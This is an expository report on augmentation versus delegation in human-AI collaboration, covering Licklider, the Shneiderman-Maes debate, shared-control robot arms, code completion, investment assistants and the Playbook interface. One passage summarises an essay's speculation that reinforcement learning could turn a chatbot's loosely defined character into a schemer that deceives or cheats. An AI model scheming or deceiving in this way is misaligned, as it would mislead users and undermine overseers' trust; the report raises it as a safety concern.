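# Delegation and augmentation in human-AI collaboration: levels of autonomy and the systems in between

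## What augmentation and delegation are

Augmentation and delegation are two ways of using a machine to get something done. A person who has to be in Los Angeles next week could use augmentation by searching for flights on a travel site. She sorts them by price, rules out the ones with a connection, and notices that a flight on Sunday evening costs half as much as any on Monday. She changes the day, compares four hotels near her meeting on a map, and books the flight and hotel herself. She could instead delegate the task by typing "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" to an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that takes actions in an environment, such as running commands or booking a ticket. The agent then books her ticket while she is at lunch.

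She gets to Los Angeles either way, but in the second case the agent chose the airport, airline, time, fare and seat, and had to decide whether "get me to" included a place to stay. It also didn't search Sunday flights, because she had said Monday. Much of the argument over the two approaches is about how often agents make choices like these, and whether she loses more from them than the hour she saved.

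### The terms

Augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can do while the person still makes the choices. A travel site augments a traveler by sorting more fares in a second than she could in a day, but it doesn't book anything until she clicks.

Delegation means giving a machine a task together with some authority to decide how to carry it out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, argue that users cannot avoid giving agents this authority, because their short, loose requests never specify every step. They study failures in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how to do the job, and exclude those in which it lacked the ability. For example, an agent asked to get a traveler to Los Angeles on Monday might choose a route with two connections and a 4 a.m. start, which completes the task but may still fail her. Tomašev, Franklin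 and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegating involves assigning responsibility as well as dividing up a task and handing out the pieces, which raises the question of who answers for the result.

The amount of authority that a person hands over with a task varies widely. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish closed delegation, where the person specifies the task completely and expects only its execution, from open delegation, where the person specifies little more than the result. Requests can fall anywhere between the two. Asking for a particular seat on a particular flight and date is nearly closed delegation, while "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" is open. Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term "discretion" for whatever the request leaves the other party to decide.

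Their account also explains why someone would leave parts of a task unspecified. Sometimes the person is saving effort, but often she doesn't know enough about local conditions to specify the task in full. The traveler, for example, can't know in the morning which seats will still be on sale in the afternoon. But an agent that can solve problems for itself follows instructions less literally, so it is more likely to do something other than what the person had in mind.

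Automation is a broader term than augmentation or delegation. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) uses a standard definition, a device or system that does all or part of something a human operator used to do or could conceivably do. The travel site and the agent both automate by this definition, since people once looked up fares by hand. Management writers often use the word more narrowly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) take automation to mean that machines take over a human task, and augmentation to mean that people work closely with machines on it. They discuss three business books that advise companies to favor augmentation, and argue in response that the two can't be neatly separated because each depends on the other over time and across an organization. The trip shows this on a small scale, since the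 site could help her choose only because it had already taken over looking up fares.

Two more words need prying apart, because writers on AI often treat them as one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement, where the user is whoever made the original request. Agency, in their usage, is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and an agent's tools limit it. (They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, so as not to get into whether software can really intend anything.)

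Agency depends on what a system can reach, and autonomy on when it has to stop and wait for someone, so a system with few tools can have high autonomy. Their example is an agent that can call a calculator and nothing else. Its agency is low because it cannot browse the web or send a message, but its autonomy is high if it runs in the background of an application all day, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. Another agent might have a browser, a file system and the ability to run code, yet stop regularly to ask its user for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy.

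Capability is also separate from autonomy. A very able agent has little autonomy if its developers require it to consult the user before each action. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision and grade it by five roles that a user can play, from operator to observer. The traveler's agent could keep the same model and booking tools but stop just before it pays, and that change would affect her afternoon more than a better model would.

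### Three questions to ask of a system

Definitions like these do not sort real products very well, since nearly every product does a bit of both. The working test below is original to this report.

1. When does the person choose: while the system is working, or beforehand?
2. How much does each choice settle, and how much does it leave to the machine?
3. Can the person revise the choice while the system acts?

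On the travel site, the traveler decides one thing with each click, such as the day or the hotel, and by the end she has decided nearly everything. She can change any of these choices until she pays. With the agent, she chooses only a city and a day, at the start. Whether she can change them later depends on how the developers built the agent and on whether she returns from lunch before it finishes.

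The second question is close to Falcone and Castelfranchi's distinction between closed and open tasks. The third is more complicated because withdrawing an instruction doesn't necessarily undo its effects. The traveler, for example, might have every right to dismiss her agent and still own a nonrefundable ticket. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on letting software act through a person's online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of delegation. The account holder must be able to withdraw permission and end the agent's access, because without that power delegation begins to resemble giving the account away. Tomašev and colleagues focus on the effects, noting that a drafted email is easy to discard but a sent email, a financial trade or a deleted database is not easy to undo. They argue that tasks with such effects call for tighter control over who may do what.

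*Choice Density* (Strick van Linschoten, 2026) proposes a measure similar to this test for writing and code made with AI. It counts the choices a person made along the way instead of asking whether they used AI. The same coding agent would score low for a programmer who never looks at its changes and high for one who reviews its plan and argues with it. That seems right, and it emphasizes use more than the product. But a count gives choosing a seat the same weight as choosing a destination, and it ignores whether a choice came early enough, or stayed open long enough, to matter.

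The answers are matters of degree and may not all place a system in the same category. Much current software is what this report calls an intermediate system, which decides some matters itself and returns others to the person during the task.

### From Licklider to the 1997 debate

The contrast between augmentation and delegation is much older than today's AI agents. The psychologist Licklider (1960) discussed it in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, when computers ran jobs from start to finish using procedures set by a programmer. People made all their choices before the program ran, so the programmer had to foresee every alternative. If an unforeseen one arose, the whole process stopped until someone extended the program.

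Licklider objected that many problems are very hard to think through in advance, and that people cannot even formulate some of them without a machine's help. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer calculates for 47 seconds and produces twenty feet of paper, which only suggests a tactic that needs further simulation. The traveler's Sunday flight is a smaller example of the same problem, since she found out what she wanted by looking.

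He proposed instead a close partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer does the routine work between decisions. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of what he had counted as thinking time went on getting into a position to think: finding data, plotting graphs, and converting six experimenters' measurements to a common form. He was the only subject and said himself that the sampling was inadequate, so the figure is anecdotal. He also remarked that what he chose to attempt had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on what was clerically feasible. If so, a machine that took over the clerical work would change which problems he picked as well as how quickly he got through them.

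Licklider distinguished this partnership from older machinery that merely extended the arm or the eye, and from automation that keeps people on to do whatever engineers could not mechanize. He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He estimated that it would last about fifteen years, but added that it could be ten or five hundred. His argument for keeping people in charge of goals applied to this interim period.

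Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, named the idea and took a longer view of it. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions, including to problems that had looked insoluble. His example is an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer called the clerk. The architect asks for a view of the hillside, tries an excavation, adds a slab and walls, looks at the result and moves the whole structure about five feet. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. By the three questions, this is nearly pure augmentation, because the architect makes many choices during the work, each choice settles only a small part of the design, and all of them can be changed.

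The computer was only part of what Engelbart wanted to improve. He listed four means by which people extend their abilities (artifacts, language, methodology and training) and thought researchers should study a trained person together with the other three. The architect gets so much out of the clerk because he has learned how to use it. The assumption that users would learn this became one of the main points of contention thirty-five years later.

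*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contrasts the two positions using excerpts from public debates at two conferences that year. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, spoke for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at things, act in quick reversible steps and see the effect at once. One of his examples plotted about 1,500 films by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to filter the films, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. He argued that an overview lets users predict what their actions will do, which gives them control and makes them willing to take responsibility for the outcome.

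He also thought that an overview shows people things they would never have asked for. When his group plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, they saw odd lines that looked like a bug in the program but turned out to be drug arrests from one county, all on the same day. He doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to anticipate such patterns. He also objected to agents because talk of intelligent, autonomous software encourages people to hold the computer responsible, and because people in emergencies tend to switch off automation whose behavior they cannot predict. The second objection drew on research into supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors a machine that runs its own moment-to-moment control, as in a cockpit or a reactor control room.

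Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, answered that the conditions for all this were disappearing. The web was too large, unstructured and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen. The new users were consumers who could not program their video recorders, and they had more and more to keep track of. She said that people with too much to do in other parts of life eventually have to delegate, and she expected the same with computers. She compared a software agent to a travel agent, who buys a ticket based on the customer's preferences. When challenged that this meant surrendering control, she replied that she did not mind giving up some of it, much as she lets a mechanic decide how to fix her car, as long as the job gets done tolerably well.

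Her best example was Kasbah, a marketplace for secondhand books and CDs that her group had tested with 200 people. A seller would tell the agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, finish within two months and hold firm on price until near the end. The agent then negotiated alone. Most of her other agents did much less. One scanned the links on the page a user was reading and recommended some of them, and another suggested films and music. By the three questions, these are closer to augmentation, since the user still chooses and can ignore the suggestion. Maes also said she had worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing.

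Maes and Shneiderman ended up fairly close in their views. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman granted that adaptive software might be useful "below the table" so long as the part people see stays predictable. Maes pointed out that they had partly been talking about different users, since Shneiderman had in mind professionals with well-organized data and she had in mind casual users of the web. Neither compared the two approaches on the same task, and Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real users. Hornbæk and colleagues trace mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the machine may start an action, a question or a change of plan, to this agreement. The dispute has continued with newer software. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using commercial AI agents for the tasks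 their makers advertise, treats those products as a revival of the 1990s agents and finds usability barriers that still limit how well people can delegate to them and oversee them.

### Hard cases

Power steering is clearly augmentation under this test. The driver makes choices continuously, and each movement of the wheel causes a small change of direction that she can correct at once. This is a simple example of shared control, in which person and machine both contribute to each action as it happens. The motor supplies much of the force, but the driver makes all the choices, so the share of the work a machine does is a poor guide to whether it augments or replaces the person's judgment.

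A person sets a thermostat once, and it then switches the heating on and off all winter. On timing alone, that is delegation. But the setting determines almost everything the thermostat does, because it has one target temperature and one switch, and anyone in the room can turn the dial. Like the agent with only a calculator, it has plenty of autonomy but hardly any agency. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for delegation even when nobody accepts the task. In their most basic sense, a person delegates by building another thing's behavior into her own plan, and that thing need not have a mind.

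Text completion becomes more like delegation as the suggestions get longer. When a phone suggests the next word, the writer chooses at every word and can delete it. When software suggests a whole paragraph, she can accept its argument, tone and order of points with one keystroke. She can still revise all of it, but she has to find the parts that are not what she meant. Automatic correction changes the text first and leaves her to undo any changes she doesn't want.

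A customer who sets up a standing bank order chooses the amount, the account and the monthly payment date in advance, leaving nothing to interpretation. Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss instructions of the form "if q, then do x" and say that a person who has fully specified q has delegated control without making the task open. The bank's software may act alone for years while deciding almost nothing, so the standing order is a borderline case of delegation as defined here. Choosing in advance is separate from leaving discretion, but the two are easily confused because requests to AI agents usually involve both. If the order does harm, it is likely to be through the third question, because the customer can cancel at any time but only if she remembers that the order exists.

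Now suppose the travel site stops listing every flight and shows the traveler only the three it ranks highest. She still chooses during the process, and she can change her mind until she pays. In Hornbæk and colleagues' textbook, this is the third of ten levels of automation, which rank ways of dividing work or authority between person and machine. The second level offers the complete set of options. The difference can be large. If 400 itineraries were on sale, the site ruled out 397, which may well have included the Sunday flight, and the traveler ruled out two.

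How much she has lost depends on where the ranking came from. She may have supplied the policy, a statement of priorities given in advance that the machine uses to rank outcomes. For example, she might have put nonstop flights ahead of cheap ones and ruled out departures before seven in the morning. The shortlist then carries out her earlier choice, and she has mainly given up the chance of finding something unexpected. If the site instead ranks flights by the commission it earns, her final pick decides very little. The screen looks the same in both cases. A link to the full list would help if she used it.

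The last case is an agent that asks permission before every step, with a traveler who approves each one without reading it. It does as well as the travel site on the first and third questions, because she acts throughout, perhaps thirty times, and could stop the agent at any point. It fails the second because she would approve whatever the screen showed, even a flight to Las Vegas, so her clicks don't select anything. She lacks situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. Without it, her approvals don't change what the agent has decided.

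She can still intervene, and she might start reading when a payment screen comes up. That helps, but it may not help much with the most serious mistakes. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents how delegated work goes wrong, and the failures these users rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These were the perceptions of people who had been prompted to think about failure, and someone hurrying through approvals would presumably notice less.

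## Systems that amplify choices as they are made

Power steering adds force to the driver's movement but lets her choose the direction. Much of the research on shared control is about machines that also change the direction, especially robot arms. A joystick has fewer directions of movement than an arm has joints, so steering an arm with one is tedious and some grasps are nearly impossible. As early as 1963, the engineer Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise.

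### Blending two commands

A shared-control system repeats four steps, often more than ten times a second. It reads the person's command, estimates what she is trying to reach, computes the movement it would make toward that goal, and combines the two movements into one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that a number of existing techniques fit a single rule:

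u = (1 − a) u_person + a u_machine

Here u_person is the person's command, u_machine is the machine's, and a is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose the person steers 10 degrees to the right, the machine would steer 5, and a is 0.4. The result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 degrees. With a at 0 she has ordinary manual control, and with a at 1 the machine ignores her. (The "policy" in the paper's title is a robot's control rule, not a statement of priorities.)

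Most of the difficulty is in setting a. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), an earlier version of the work, ties a to the robot's confidence that it has the right goal. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the hand's distance to the predicted object and D is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. With a 40-centimeter cutoff, confidence is 0.5 when the hand is 20 centimeters away. A timid robot raises its share of control as its confidence grows but never takes full control, while an aggressive one takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

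Eight students tried both the aggressive and timid settings, moving their own arms to guide the robot toward one of two objects. When the object was hard to reach and the robot had identified it correctly, aggressive help was faster for every student. When the robot had the wrong object, the timid setting was faster because the students had less unwanted help to overcome. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. That figure is rough, given eight people and one kind of task, but it suggests that a system should be right quite often before it takes over.

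If the person wants to pass an obstacle on the right and the machine is heading left, averaging their commands equally can drive the arm straight into it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in *SAPS*, which applies the blending rule to a vision-language-action model, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They compared three ways of setting *a*, and in all three the model acts alone while the person's joystick is still.

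- Equal blending sets a to 0.5 whenever she moves the stick.
- Takeover sets a to 0, so her command replaces the model's.
- Agreement blending uses a = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The model's share is above 0.99 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and below 0.01 when they are opposed.

Fourteen people used each method in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup.

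| Success rate | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement blending | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

A model that almost always failed alone still roughly doubled people's success on the real arm, even though people steered less than half the time. Equal blending did not improve results in simulation, probably because one task required a steady movement against the model's. Takeover worked best on the real arm, but it hardly counts as shared control as defined here, because the person and model take turns. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting the person choose when to step in. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a study of people driving a telepresence robot, also found that shared control and switching between manual and automatic driving produced similar results.

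*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with Bayes' rule. The system treats the joystick command as imprecise evidence of the movement the person wants, and looks for movements that fit the command and are also plausible under the model. If the model finds two good ways to grasp a cup, pushing the joystick left should move the arm toward the grasp on the left rather than to a point halfway between the two. When people used the system to put a grape in a drawer, the arm took shorter paths than with linear blending or a joystick alone.

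### Estimating the goal

Vision-language-action models get their goal from a written or spoken instruction. Older systems had to infer it from the person's movements, and the simplest method is to assume that she wants the object nearest her hand. That ignores where her hand came from. Dragan and Srinivasa instead measure how much of a detour her path would be for each possible goal, by comparing the best route that passes through her current position with the best direct route from where she started. The probability of a goal falls exponentially as the detour grows.

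Suppose her hand started 7 centimeters from a cup and 12 from a bottle. It has moved 6 centimeters and is now 5 from the cup and 7 from the bottle. Reaching the cup this way would take 11 centimeters in total, 4 more than the direct route, while reaching the bottle would take 13, only 1 more. If each extra centimeter divides an object's likelihood by e, and the two objects were equally likely at the start, the bottle's probability is e^(−1)/(e^(−1) + e^(−4)), or about 95 percent, even though the cup is closer. On recordings from the eight students, this method identified the right object for much more of each movement than the nearest-object rule did. The comparison was biased toward this method because the target was always the farther object, but the method still did better after a rough allowance for that.

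On a crowded table, several goals can remain plausible until the last moment. A system that waits for one to stand out gives no help until then, and one that picks early may pick wrongly. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that helps without settling on a single goal. It keeps a probability for every goal, scores each possible movement by how well it would serve each goal, and takes the movement with the best average score, weighted by those probabilities.

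Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that she wants a cup and a 40 percent chance that she wants a canteen, both somewhere ahead. Moving forward saves two seconds whichever she wants. Turning toward the cup saves three seconds if she wants the cup and loses three if she wants the canteen, so it saves 0.6 seconds on average. The robot therefore moves forward and waits to turn until her commands make her goal clearer. If the hand is directly between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, so the robot leaves the choice to her.

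Two details keep the robot from acting too strongly on its own guess. It updates its probabilities only from her commands, because if it also counted the arm's actual motion, it would treat its own help as evidence that the guess was right. The calculation also penalizes departures from her commands. The robot never moves just to find out what she wants, because the calculation assumes that her goal will become clear at the next step.

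### Helping without a goal

Any method of this kind can fail if the person's real goal is missing from the list. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses no list and has the machine increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. Empowerment is defined as the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of her actions and the state that follows. In simple settings, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes she can reach, so someone who can reach eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach sixteen has 4.

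In one example, a robot operates four doors for a person. A robot that infers goals might open door B when the person wants door C. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both, since each leads somewhere new. Opening door A or D adds no options, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues compared inferring a person's goal with maximizing the person's empowerment, using a grid where a robot can move the heavy blocks surrounding a simulated person. When the robot had two possible goals to choose from and one was correct, inference freed the person every time, in an average of 2.6 steps. When the real goal was missing from the list, inference succeeded only 55 percent of the time. Sometimes the robot put a block on top of the goal, and the person stood beside it, giving no further clues. Maximizing empowerment always succeeded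 but averaged 4.8 steps. It seems the better choice when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but a poor one when the goal is obvious.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that could override the thrusters but could not see the landing site. People landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent of the time with one that was also rewarded for empowerment. The second copilot learned to steady the craft. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in real time, so the reward used the spread of positions that random actions could reach. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented landing, because a person has more options in the air than on the ground.

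### When people prefer less help

Javdani and colleagues had ten people with robotics experience pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, using both their system and an older one that predicts a single goal before blending. The new system was faster, as the users recognized, and needed less input. But the users leaned toward the older system, with an average answer of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the older system) to 7 (prefer the new one). The researchers had expected the opposite, though with so few people the result was not statistically significant. One user disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own" but granted that the new system was quicker after some practice.

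Later studies also find a gap between how well people do with these systems and how they feel about them. Song and colleagues asked 17 novices to tidy a table using their system and a joystick, in random order. The system took less mental and physical effort, but people trusted it less and were less likely to say it did what they wanted. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms. On the real arm, assistance reduced his task times by 15.5 percent without lowering his success rate, but he still ranked plain manual control first.

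But none of the thirteen people in Zhou and colleagues' main study on the real arm ranked manual control first. They rated its workload about twice as high as he did. This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 study, in which students welcomed aggressive help on hard tasks if the robot was right, but were split over it on easy ones. Some chose the timid setting for the easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. People seem to want help roughly in proportion to how badly they would do without it, so a designer who measures only speed will tend to give experts too much help.

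People can also feel in control of a robot they aren't moving themselves. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine using household robots with four levels of autonomy. Participants largely kept their sense of agency when a robot acted alone if they had programmed it themselves. For riskier jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they more strongly preferred robots that put their control first.

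### Completing text and code

Software that completes text needs a rule for where to stop, because longer suggestions take more decisions away from the writer. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) bases this rule on empowerment. The assistant should write the predictable lines of a program, since typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result, and stop when the program could go several ways.

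The assistant was trained on existing programs, without anyone having to label where the important decisions are. A language model estimated how likely each next piece of text was, and each training example was the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 1/16, pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 are all kept because their product is about 0.65. If the next piece has a probability of 0.05, the product drops to about 0.03 and the example ends before that piece.

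Eighteen programmers compared the trained assistant with a standard one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained assistant 78 percent of the time. It made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the standard one. Its suggestions were about half as long, and people deleted less of what they had accepted. The tasks were competition puzzles and the model was small, so the results might differ for a stronger assistant in a large codebase. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to importance, because the assistant would complete a programmer's security mistake if it were common enough for the model to predict.

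### Recommending and extending

For bigger decisions, a system can propose an answer or respond to the person's own. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one assistant of each kind, both on GPT-4o, and had 21 people use both. Nearly all had experience investing in exchange-traded funds. They were asked to use a simulated trading site to build a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, choosing from 31 funds.

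Participants first invested without help. They then revised the portfolio twice, once with each assistant, in random order. One assistant, RecommendAI, had a button that returned a list of funds to buy or sell. The other, ExtendAI, asked them to write down their plan and reasons, then returned the same text with comments added in bold. Its instructions were to point out gaps, such as two funds that overlapped, and to avoid recommending particular funds. Each assistant could respond only once.

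People using ExtendAI took about 17 minutes, compared with 9 for RecommendAI, and spent nearly half of that time writing the plan. They looked at 20 funds on average, compared with 13 for RecommendAI users. They also made slightly fewer trades and added slightly more countries to their portfolios (3.0 compared with 2.3), but RecommendAI users balanced industries slightly better. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the study is weak evidence that either assistant led to better portfolios.

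The ratings differed more. With RecommendAI, 18 of the 21 felt confident in their decisions, but only 9 were satisfied after seeing how the portfolio had performed. With ExtendAI, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. The performance was based on invented prices, so satisfaction is a poor test of a decision. Still, the drop could mean people relied on recommendations they did not fully understand. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a shorter paper on the same experiment, also reports that people tended to blame RecommendAI for bad results and seemed to feel more ownership of decisions they made with ExtendAI.

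Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Those who liked recommendations found them easier to act on and more likely to raise something new. Others complained that the recommendations arrived before they had thought about the problem. ExtendAI's comments came too late for people who already had a finished plan, and they tended to defend the plan and dismiss them. ExtendAI helped most when people were still making up their minds.

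In the traveler's case, RecommendAI would offer her three flights. ExtendAI would first have her write out her reasons for traveling on Monday, which is a lot of work for buying a plane ticket. It might then point out that nothing in those reasons ruled out Sunday evening.

### Predicting what the person would have done

A more ambitious form of completion would predict the whole finished piece of work. The online essay *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes training language models to predict what a user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. The model would take the current state of something, such as a draft or an inbox, along with evidence of what the user wants, and produce a new state. If a user asked for an essay on the Civil War, the model would predict the essay that user would write after several hours of research.

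The answer depends on which extra resources the model imagines. The author describes four versions, each further from anything that could happen, for a user who wants a piece of fiction she will really like:

1. She works alone for a few hours and writes a short story.
2. She spends a year on it.
3. She also has money to hire people, from an editor for $1,000 to a film crew for $1 million.
4. A helpful assistant does everything, for free, from one written request. This is how people already use chatbots.

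The argument for safety rests on the first version. There is a fact about what a person would write in an afternoon, and developers can compare a model's predictions with things she has written. A model that keeps to such predictions should deceive or cheat only where she would. The chatbot's helpful character matches no real person, so there is no fact about what it would do in a new situation. The author suspects that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could more easily turn such a loosely defined character into a schemer, but calls this a wild guess.

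The author also concedes that there is less ground truth for the more hypothetical versions. Nobody knows what a person would produce after spending a year on one email to her manager. The hired helpers in the third version might lie to her, so an accurate model would have to simulate their lies. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model trained to maximize reward is hardly predicting what anyone would do. The version with the firmest ground truth is the safest, but it offers the least because it cannot do better than the user herself.

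Even the first version has less ground truth than it seems to. If the model writes the story, the user never does, so nobody can check the prediction of what she would have written. Doing the work would also have changed her mind. The traveler did not want a Sunday flight until she saw the price, so a model that predicts her choice has to predict both that she would see the price and how she would react.

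It is also doubtful that this is always amplification. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks for a table at seven at a Thai restaurant she will love. She chooses once, at the start, and the model picks the restaurant and books it. By the three questions, this is delegation, however the model learned to choose. The author's own experiment was closer to augmentation. Claude Opus 4 drafted the essay from rough notes and samples of earlier writing, and the author then combined several drafts, edited heavily and wrote some parts from scratch.

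### Limits of amplification

A system that amplifies a person's choices can work only as fast as the person makes them. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, allowing 12 seconds for each step. A skilled operator working by hand completed 47 percent of the steps, while the model alone completed 91 percent. With three times as long, the operator completed 87 percent. The model with human corrections did best, at 95 percent. It needed input only 14 percent of the time, but someone had to watch for those moments.

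Even small choices can use up a person's attention when there are many of them. The better code assistant in Ellis and colleagues' study made 208 suggestions in 15 minutes, about one every four seconds, and programmers accepted one in twelve. They could ignore many of the rest at a glance, but a plausible wrong suggestion takes time to read.

Amplification also makes it easier to carry out a bad idea. Some investors in Reicherts and colleagues' study were reacting to the latest market news and dismissed ExtendAI's comments about diversification. One admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy, and another said that the assistant's agreement would make him overconfident. Empowerment does not guard against this, because it measures how many outcomes a person can reach, regardless of whether any of them are good for that person.

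The help can also change the choice it is meant to support. With RecommendAI, 45 percent of trades came straight from the list, and one investor said he had followed it without much thought. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students followed the robot's motion without realizing that they were no longer in control. The blending rule doesn't account for this effect, because it treats the person's command as entirely her own. Suppose she starts at 10 degrees, sees the arm settle at 8, and relaxes her hand to match. The next blend is 6.8 degrees. If she keeps matching the arm, the fifth is about 5.4, close to the machine's target of 5, although the machine's share never rose above 0.4.

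## Systems that act on instructions given in advance

A person using a shared-control arm has to keep a hand on the stick the whole time. Someone who plans to be elsewhere has to give instructions beforehand, in a form a machine can act on without her. Much of the early work on such instructions came from military aviation, which was short of operators. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) cite an estimate that each unmanned aircraft then flying over Afghanistan needed four or five controllers, who often steered by joystick. DARPA, the US defense research agency that funded their work, wanted one person to direct five or more aircraft.

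### What delegation requires

Christopher Miller's *Delegation Architectures* bases its model on how people manage one another and lists six requirements. The supervisor keeps responsibility for the result and enough authority to match it. She can give detailed or loose orders. The subordinate knows the field well enough to be useful. The supervisor knows what the subordinate is bad at, and either avoids asking for it or gives closer instructions. The two share a language for discussing tasks, goals and constraints directly. Finally, delegating opens a window of authority within which the subordinate may act alone. The supervisor can attach conditions, such as checking with her before a certain step, but handing over more authority saves her more work.

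An AI agent that books travel meets some of these requirements better than others. It has a lot of information about flights, and the traveler can instruct it in English. But she may have little idea what it does badly, and she can widen or narrow its authority only if the developers gave her a way.

### Five kinds of instruction

Miller thinks the shared language should support five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty.

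| Instruction | The subordinate's duty | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Achieve it by any means, or report that it can't | "Get me to Los Angeles by noon on Monday" |
| Plan | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | "Book the 8 a.m. nonstop, then a room at the hotel next to the office" |
| Things to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if not | "No overnight flights" |
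| Things to include | Do or achieve them if possible, and report if not | "An aisle seat and a room with a desk" |
| Policy | Get the best result it can by the stated priorities | "Arriving before noon matters most, then flying nonstop, then price" |

Goals and plans go wrong in different ways. Suppose a traveler needs to fly to a meeting, and the 8 a.m. flight is likely to land three hours late. An agent given the goal of getting her there on time should look for another flight. An agent given a plan that includes booking the 8 a.m. flight should book it anyway, because it is responsible only for the steps and she remains responsible for the outcome. She would miss her meeting even though the agent had followed her instructions.

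Of the five kinds of instruction, only a policy doesn't require the agent to report failure. Some flight always has the highest score, even when every flight is bad, so an agent given only a policy will always find one to buy. Miller intended people to combine the five, and most ordinary requests do. "Get me to Los Angeles by noon on Monday, no overnight flights, and keep it cheap" contains a goal, a thing to avoid and a rough policy.

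### Calling a play

Playbook, the system that Miller and his colleagues built on these ideas, is named after the book of set plays that a sports team learns. Miller's example is the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. The captain only has to call the play's name. Miller (2014) explains in *Trust and Delegation* that the name stands for a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. The players choose their own routes and timing, but they can't switch to a running play, even one that would gain just as much ground.

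The Playbook prototype applied this to unmanned combat aircraft. The operator and the planning software shared a task model, which is a tree of tasks. At the top is "perform mission," which branches into types of mission. A ground attack must include a flight in, an attack and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defenses, and the tree lists three ways to do that. The flight in must begin with a takeoff, which the operator doesn't need to mention because it is already in the tree.

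An operator planning a raid on an airfield would go through these steps:

1. She chooses a play. The prototype offered three, and she picks "Airfield Denial."
2. She adds the four stipulations that this play requires, which are a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She sets each by clicking on a map.
3. She adds any other stipulations she cares about, such as which aircraft to use or whether they fly in formation. The planner can gray out options that her earlier choices have made impossible.
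4. She presses "Finish Plan," which hands the unfinished plan to the planner. It fills in the rest and shows her the result, and she can take back any of her choices.
5. If no plan is feasible, the planner reports why. The target might be too far away for the aircraft's fuel, for example.

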